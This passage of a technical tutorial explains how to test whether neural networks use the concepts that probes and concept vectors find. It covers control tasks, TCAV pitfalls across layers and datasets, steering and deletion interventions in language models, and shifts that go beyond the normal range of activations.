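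Using small patches didn't guarantee that the network used the right part of the image either. With species-wide labels, it often used the bird's head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail, since the head can be enough to identify the species. Training on labels for individual photographs would penalise this shortcut whenever the tail is hidden or unusual, provided that the annotators label only what they can see. In one CUB photograph, only the head is visible, but the annotator still described the body and tail.

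## Testing whether the network uses the concept found

High accuracy shows only that the activations predict the concept. For example, a network that predicts the colour of a bird's tail from its head can score well on "grey tail" without representing what the tail looks like. The vector may also represent something besides the concept, and the network's output may not depend on the vector, so each possibility needs its own test.

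### Choosing a measure of accuracy

Only a probe's errors on held-out examples are informative, and how to measure them depends on what the labels mean.

$R^2$ is suitable for measurements such as nuclear area because it penalises predictions of the wrong size. If the true areas in three patches are 40, 50 and 60 and the probe predicts 10, 20 and 30, the probe ranks the patches correctly, but the held-out $R^2$ is 1 − 2,700/200 = −12.5.

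The size of an error has no fixed meaning for ratings, so a rank correlation is better. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 for the probe above, and recoding the top rating from 3 to 10 doesn't change it.

For categorical labels, class-balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each category. With two categories, a probe that always gives the more common answer scores 50%, however rare the other category is. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied networks that count open brackets in computer code, where high counts are rare, and found that overall and class-balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55.

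### Control tasks

A probe can also do well on held-out examples by recognising something simpler than the concept, such as the individual word or the bird species. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this could affect probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. Because grammar doesn't help predict these labels, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label.

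Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real labels could easily come from memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real labels.

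Hewitt and Liang's control task can detect a probe that recognises words, because it gives each word a random label and the same words come up again in the test sentences. Shuffling the labels example by example can't, because no probe can predict such labels on held-out examples. The equivalent for the bird photographs would be to give each species a random "yes" or "no" for "black wings". A probe that predicts these labels on new photographs must be recognising the species.

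*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activations from different points in a language model's written reasoning. The probes predict success or failure, and the success rate depends partly on the position in the text. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. Probes trained on the real labels ranked successes above failures more reliably than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale from 0 to 1, so they had learned more than the position.

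*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has a single label, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. A probe may therefore score low on a control task because the layer makes words hard to identify, not because the probe is too simple to memorise them.

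### Vectors that represent more than their label

Finding out what else a vector represents requires data in which the concepts can vary separately. Nicolson and colleagues built such a dataset, called Elements, from pictures of coloured and textured shapes, and trained networks on three versions of it. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

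This affects the TCAV scores. In the network for which only triangles were red, "red" scored high for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of the definition of that class. Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to use red, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images. Its perfect accuracy suggests that it doesn't need red, but it may still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle. Testing it on red squares would help show whether it does.

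They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any scores. The CAVs of mutually exclusive colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" vector also represented "not blue". One can also score images directly. If the "red" vector gives triangles higher scores than squares of the same colour, it represents shape as well. For measured concepts, the equivalent is to check whether the vector's predictions vary with a second measurement among examples with the same value of the first.

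In Nicolson and colleagues' skin-cancer example, CAVs for clinical signs were only 50 to 65% accurate with random images as negatives. Using images in which a doctor had marked the sign as absent raised this to between 60 and 75%. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" then resembled the one for "irregular vascular structures" more than any other, probably because both represented visible blood vessels. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of vectors gives meaningful TCAV scores for the clinical signs. Training a vector to separate images of regular structures from images of irregular ones might isolate the difference.

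### Layers and positions

The same concept can also get contradictory scores in different layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, "cross" seemed to count in favour of the class at one layer and against it at the next, although the shape CAVs were over 93% accurate at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, "striped" supported "tiger" near the output but had no clear effect in earlier layers.

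Nicolson and colleagues scored how well the layers agree on the direction of the effect, from 0 if they are evenly split to 1 if they all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs. However, 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% for the photographs were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in those cases.

The disagreement arises because moving an early layer's activations along its CAV also moves the later layer's activations, but usually not along the later layer's CAV. The two movements can match for every input only if the layers in between compute the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly after each step along the early CAV, which is very unlikely in ordinary networks. Even when Nicolson and colleagues searched directly for a matching vector in the later layer, some mismatch remained.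 They therefore advise testing several layers.

In convolutional networks, a CAV has separate weights for each position in the image, and the length of the vector at each position indicates which regions matter. When the training examples had stripes only on the left, the right side of the vector was close to zero. Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors on a network that had to recognise striped triangles on the left. "Stripes on the left" scored high on TCAV, while "stripes on the right" often scored no better than a random vector. The dependence on position is useful here, but it can mislead an analyst who thinks the vector represents stripes anywhere in the image. Plotting the lengths reveals the problem, and flipping the example images can reduce it. In the skin-cancer network, flipping made the vector for dark image borders more accurate, although it remained strongest at the top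 of the image.

### The same concept from different photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier using each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both, they trained one CAV on each collection. When tested on their own collections, the CAVs scored a photograph with the concept higher than one without it 92% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine of only 0.078, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees.

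The two sources of examples differed in many ways. For instance, dogs appeared in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Part of the angle may also arise because CAVs are filters, which depend on whatever else varies in the photographs.

The choice of photographs also affects explanations that don't use CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the classifier's answers from people's concept labels. The main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand" and "ice rink" when the photographs came from ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" when they came from Pascal. The researchers recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data. An analyst can also train a vector on each of two image collections and test it on the other.

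They raise another doubt about such explanations. The explanation for "bathroom" used concepts such as "toilet" and "shower", which were harder to predict from a network's features than "bathroom" itself. This makes it less plausible that the classifier detects a toilet first and infers the bathroom from it. The evidence is indirect, because the features came from a different network.

### Shifting activations

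Testing whether the output depends on a concept requires an intervention. The analyst adds a multiple of the concept vector to the activations, runs the remaining layers, and records how the output changes. A sensitivity score, by contrast, describes only the effect of an infinitely small step.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested the gradient used by TCAV and a larger step along the concept vector against changes to real images. They raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in lymph-node images, so that a network trained on them would learn to use contrast. Then they changed the contrast of test images by 3% and measured how much each prediction moved. The larger step correctly predicted which of two images would be more affected 92% of the time, while the gradient was right 45% of the time, about the same as guessing. With textures on pictures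 of clothing, the figures were 64% and 53%, so the larger step had less of an advantage.

Because random vectors also change the output, Pfau and colleagues compare each concept vector with vectors trained on shuffled concept labels. They tested two combinations of concept and class that they considered unrelated, colour for aprons and texture for sharks. The t-test used with TCAV always gave a significant effect for these, but the comparison with shuffled labels gave none after a correction for multiple tests.

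### A stricter test for graded concepts

With yes-or-no labels, an intervention succeeds if it moves the output in the right direction, because the labels don't specify how far it should move. Measured labels do. The covariance pattern $a$ is the average change in the activations when the concept rises by one unit, so a shift of $k$ units is

$$z'=z+k\,a,$$

provided that nothing else tends to vary with the concept. The measured concept should then change by $k$. Suppose a language model gives a person's birth year as 1902, and shifts of 10, 20 and 30 years produce the answers 1912, 1922 and 1932. The vector passes. If all three shifts produce 1941, it passes a test for "later" but fails this one.

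The probe that supplied the vector can't be used to measure the effect of adding it. For a linear probe with weights $w$, adding $w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the activations always raises the probe's prediction by exactly 1, even if the probe learned from random labels. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate the step that brings a classifier to a chosen probability, which is a convenient way to set the size of a shift but isn't evidence that the shift worked.

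If the network outputs the quantity itself, as with birth years, that output can be used to measure the effect of a shift. Otherwise, one can fit a separate probe to a later layer. When the true value rises by 1, the prediction of a least-squares probe with an $R^2$ of 0.8 rises by only 0.8 on average, so a successful one-unit shift should change the prediction by about 0.8. In a tumour classifier, the probe would test whether the shift changed the represented nuclear area by the intended amount. To test whether the size of the effect on the tumour score is realistic, one would compare it with the effect of changing nuclear area in the images, as Pfau and colleagues did with contrast.

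*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) divides the change in a model's answer by the change that should have occurred:

$$E=\frac{|o^*-o|}{|o'-o|}.$$

For 5,678 + 1,234, the original answer $o$ is 6,912. Replacing the first number with 9,999 should give $o'$ = 11,233. If transferring the activations for 9,999 produces the answer $o^*$ = 11,233, then $E=1$. But $E$ is also 1 if the answer is 2,591, which is equally far from $o$ in the wrong direction, so a test of units should leave out the absolute values.

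### Interventions on language models

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) came close to such a test. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B for numbers such as birth years and populations and looked for directions in its activations that predicted its answers. Seven directions together predicted birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91. When they shuffled the labels, they found no predictive directions.

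They then shifted the activations along one direction at a time in 80 steps. For Karl Popper, born in 1902, increasingly large shifts along the main birth-year direction gave answers of 1929, 1932 and 1941. Shifts the other way gave 1887 and 1882, then 1619, and later 1888 and 1815. The rank correlation between shift and answer was 0.91. For the population of the German town of Zittau, it was 0.98, although the first step up changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million and the largest shifts gave 7.5 billion.

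These directions put the answers roughly in order, but they would fail a test of whether the answers change by the right number of units. Heinzerling and Inui tested only the order, because they did not express their steps in years or inhabitants. The rank correlation, averaged over 100 people or places per property, was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.65 for population.

The birth-year shifts also changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but side effects were common across properties. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for others, which suggests that some directions encode numerical size in general.

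Concepts without natural units are harder to compare. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) notes that the same multiplier may move one trait twice as far as another. To correct for this, it finds the range over which each vector works, for instance from −0.6 to 0.5, and relabels the ends −1 and 1. A setting of 1 then means the upper end of the usable range, which may still be a different amount for each trait.

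Averages can also hide failures. If a shift raises the output by 3 for 70 inputs and lowers it by 2 for the other 30, the average change is an increase of 1.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore also measures the share of inputs for which the output moves the wrong way.

A weak effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept, because the effect also depends on how one intervenes. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen sentiment, political leaning and signs of depression in the answers of five language models. Adding a fixed vector made the answer more expressive than the original in 13.4% of comparisons, with ties counted as failures. A filter that scales the activations' existing component along one direction did so in 50.1%, and asking the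 model in the prompt did so in 74.4%.

### Deleting a concept

Researchers often delete the activations' component along a concept's vector, instead of adding to it, and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Jiang shows that this usually doesn't remove the concept. Suppose a layer stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. Accuracy may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy the network uses, and neither result shows whether the network needs $y$.

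Real networks behaved this way. In one that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the deletion, and a newly fitted probe was 98.8% accurate afterwards. Jiang therefore deletes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. The accuracy of two pretrained models fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random directions. Deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02% for one model on the odd-or-even task. The concept could still remain in a nonlinear form that these probes miss.

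### Shifts beyond the normal range

Large shifts can produce activations that no real input would. Suppose a layer's two activations are always equal and lie between 0 and 10. Moving (2, 2) by 6 along the first activation gives (8, 2). Each number is within the usual range, but the network never produces this pair, so the later layers were not trained on it and may not handle it sensibly. Staying within the observed range along the vector, as Heinzerling and Inui did, therefore doesn't rule out unrealistic activations.

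Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention can produce activation vectors unlike those from real inputs. These differences are harmless if they don't affect the later layers, but they can activate pathways that normal inputs never use. The output may then change as the analyst predicted, even though the network doesn't normally compute its answer that way. One safeguard is to measure how far each shifted activation vector lies from the nearest real ones, and compare this with the usual distance between real ones.

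In language models, very large shifts also make different inputs hard to tell apart. These models repeatedly normalise their activations, which roughly means dividing them by their length. Normalising turns the activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3) into (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are easy to tell apart. Adding 100 to the first number in each pair before normalising gives about (1.00, 0.04) and (1.00, 0.03), which are nearly identical.

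Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that the output stops depending on the prompt as the shift grows ever larger. Across eleven language models, the probability that a concept appeared in the text mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the shift grew, so equal increases in the shift had unequal effects. Even small shifts made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Similarly, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that weakening a direction linked to overconfidence made models' stated confidence more accurate, but that in most settings the benefit peaked at a moderate strength.

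Shifting activations in a straight line can also take them outside their normal range when the concept follows a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. Moving in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

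For ages, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the corresponding distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. A single vector for "one year older" would therefore fail a test of units over a long range, even though the model represents ages in order. Following the curve may also produce abnormal activations, because the curve only interpolates between the averages. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters and little sign that the model uses the space between them.
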